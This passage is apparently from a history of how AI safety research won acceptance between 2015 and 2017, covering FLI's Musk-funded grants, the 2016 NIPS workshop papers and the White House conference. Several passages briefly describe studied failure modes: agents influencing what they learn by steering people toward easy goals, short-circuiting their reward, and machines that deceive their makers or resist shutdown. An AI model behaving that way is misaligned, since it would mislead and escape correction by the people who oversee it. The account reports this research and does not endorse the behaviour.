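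Although much of the agreement was superficial, it also helped bring in money. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015), FLI's announcement, quotes Musk as saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." He said he agreed with them and was therefore giving $10 million. Musk had been warning about AI for months and needed little persuasion from LeCun, but the letter showed him that serious scientists might apply for the money.

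### FLI's grants

Musk's donation became public on 15 January, and FLI asked for research proposals soon afterwards. Nearly 300 teams applied, and on 1 July FLI announced awards to 37 of them, worth roughly $7 million over up to three years. Musk's donation supplied $6 million, and Open Philanthropy added $1.186 million because good proposals would otherwise have gone without funding. Open Philanthropy called the programme the first that explicitly sought to fund mainstream academic work on the subject.

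Like the letter, the grants covered both the near and the distant future. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI received one to study how to keep superintelligent systems aligned with human values, and Michael Webb of Stanford received one to study AI's effect on the economy. Three projects, including ones at Berkeley and Oxford, were about how a machine could learn what people want by observing them. Thomas Dietterich, one of the founders of machine learning, planned to study how a learning system could recognise situations its designers had not foreseen. Dietterich was president of AAAI, and his predecessor, Manuela Veloso, also received a grant, so applying was evidently respectable.

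FLI described the projects by topic and did not count how many went to machine-learning groups. Open Philanthropy thought that fashionable areas of AI such as deep learning were "somewhat under-represented", and suspected that the competition's terms were partly responsible. The schedule was short, universities could take no more than 15% for overheads, and FLI told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 had a better chance. Several applicants considered withdrawing because the likely funding did not justify the work of applying, and some strong proposals from leading institutions disappeared between the two rounds.

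Most of the grants were small. The largest was $1.5 million, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015), which leaves an average of about $158,000 for each of the other 36. Farquhar assumed that one company researcher cost $300,000 a year. A deep-learning professor whom Google or Facebook was trying to hire had little financial reason to apply. But $158,000 could pay for a year or two of work by a doctoral student or theorist that no other programme was likely to fund.

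The announcement also shows how hard it was to separate the subject from the films. FLI published it the week a new *Terminator* film opened. Tegmark said the Terminator scenario was dangerous because it distracted people from the real problems, not because it would happen. Engadget nevertheless described the aim as keeping AI from going down Skynet's path, and a press report on the Oxford Martin School's website had the headline *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*.

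### Workshops and papers in 2016

Researchers next needed places to present such work to people outside the safety groups. In the summer of 2016 the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, a respected technical meeting, accepted the interruptibility paper by Orseau and Armstrong. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came out at about the same time. That December NIPS held a workshop called Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, which covered both long-term and current problems.

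Three of the six long-term safety papers on Krakovna's NIPS list came from this workshop. The best known of the six was *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a main-conference paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan of Berkeley. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a machine watches a person do a task well and works out what reward the person is pursuing. Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues instead had the person teach the machine. A person teaching a robot to make coffee, for example, will slow down and show it each step, because someone working as efficiently as possible may do several things too quickly for the robot to see why they matter.

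Two of the workshop papers examined what could go wrong with this approach. Armstrong and Jan Leike studied an agent that learns its reward while trying to collect it. Such an agent may have an incentive to influence what it learns, for example by steering people towards a goal that is easy to achieve. Smitha Milli, Hadfield-Menell and Russell looked at the drawbacks of making a robot too obedient. A robot that always does as it is told will also obey an order given by mistake.

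Of the six papers, only the "intrinsic fear" proposal, which Lipton wrote with four Microsoft researchers, was clearly a company paper. Other links to companies were looser. Abbeel, who co-wrote two of the papers, had been named an adviser to OpenAI when it started, and Leike joined DeepMind around the end of the year. Companies were hiring and consulting people who did this research, but most of the papers still came from universities, and Russell's group at Berkeley was especially prominent.

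A student could now publish on alignment at NIPS and put the paper on a job application like any other. But researchers had to present this work as a contribution to reinforcement learning, and reviewers could accept it without having an opinion on whether machines would become dangerous.

### Polite indifference

By 2016 Krueger no longer met much open mockery. When strangers at conferences asked what he worked on, he would say AI safety, and explain that this meant trying to stop AI from taking over the world and killing everyone. They would say that was cool and mention their own subject, such as computer vision. If he asked whether they were worried that AI might kill everyone, they usually said not really, and the conversation returned to their research. Krueger felt as though people thought he was in a cult and wanted to change the subject politely.

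Krueger has compressed many conversations into one, but the story fits what he reports about Bengio, who moved fairly quickly from calling the concern nonsense to calling it valid. Bengio now thought it was probably good for a few people to work on it, although there were more pressing problems. Machine-learning researchers were used to colleagues who studied odd questions with no obvious use, and they tolerated work on long-term safety in the same way, which did not require them to believe that human extinction was likely.

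People at the White House conference were less receptive to concerns about long-term AI. It was the third of four conferences on AI that the Obama administration planned, and the only one about safety. Ed Felten, the official who had the idea for it, did not think a robot apocalypse was likely, and most of the audience seemed to agree. When Richard Mallah of FLI spoke about instrumental goals and loss of control, people listened quietly but asked him no questions in the discussion afterward. A government contractor told the note-taker he was glad the government was not worried about such things.

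Yet many of the other speakers described problems that alignment researchers would have recognised. Several discussed how hard it is to write down a good objective for a machine, and inverse reinforcement learning came up repeatedly as a way to give machines values. Horvitz talked about agents that short-circuit their own reward. The note-taker thought *Concrete Problems* was essentially similar to much of MIRI's work, in somewhat different language, but that mainstream researchers had received it far better. He overstated the similarity, because MIRI proved theorems and *Concrete Problems* proposed experiments. But he was right that an audience could reject a problem Mallah described in a superintelligence yet accept it when Amodei described it in a cleaning robot.

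Even supporters thought some stigma remained. In January 2017 FLI held a successor to the Puerto Rico conference at Asilomar, which CSER also attended (CSER, 2017). Speakers there called for an end to the taboo on AI safety research, and the audience applauded. Applause from a room full of AI researchers suggests that the taboo had weakened by then.

### Advocacy or technical progress

The letter, the grants and the papers followed one another so closely that advocates could easily claim credit for these changes. The effect of the money is the easiest to trace. An FLI grant supported Christiano's work on *Concrete Problems*, and Farquhar's estimates include no technical research at universities until 2016, the year he assumed FLI's grantees began spending.

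Some members of an AAAI panel had recommended similar research in 2009, and Russell and colleagues quoted their recommendation in the article that accompanied the letter. The panel's chairs were as respected as anyone at the Puerto Rico conference, yet the recommendation led to almost nothing. MIRI and FHI had been making the case for even longer. By 2015 deep networks could recognise photographs and play Atari games, so an argument that began with "suppose AI becomes very capable" sounded less fanciful. The comparison with 2009 is imperfect because the panel had been sceptical about the danger and did not have $10 million to offer for research.

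Technical progress alone was not enough to gain the subject acceptance either. AlexNet won the ImageNet competition in 2012 and DeepMind's Atari results followed a year later, but Farquhar found no spending on long-term safety at companies or universities in 2014. Most of the researchers closest to this progress took it as a reason to build larger networks. Without the grants and the open letter, they might still have turned to safety as their agents began to exploit badly chosen rewards, but probably later.

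Amodei had seen real systems fail and had read Bostrom, and both influenced him. In 2015, a year before *Concrete Problems*, he helped Open Philanthropy assess applications for FLI's grants, so he had seen what safety work other researchers would do with funding.

Technical progress seems to have had more influence on which ideas researchers accepted. By 2016 they were willing to discuss wrong objectives and reward hacking, which they could find in their own programs, but few took seriously the idea of a machine that would deceive its makers or resist shutdown, because nobody had built one. Krueger believes the next large change in attitudes came from large language models, which began to show researchers that the problems were real.
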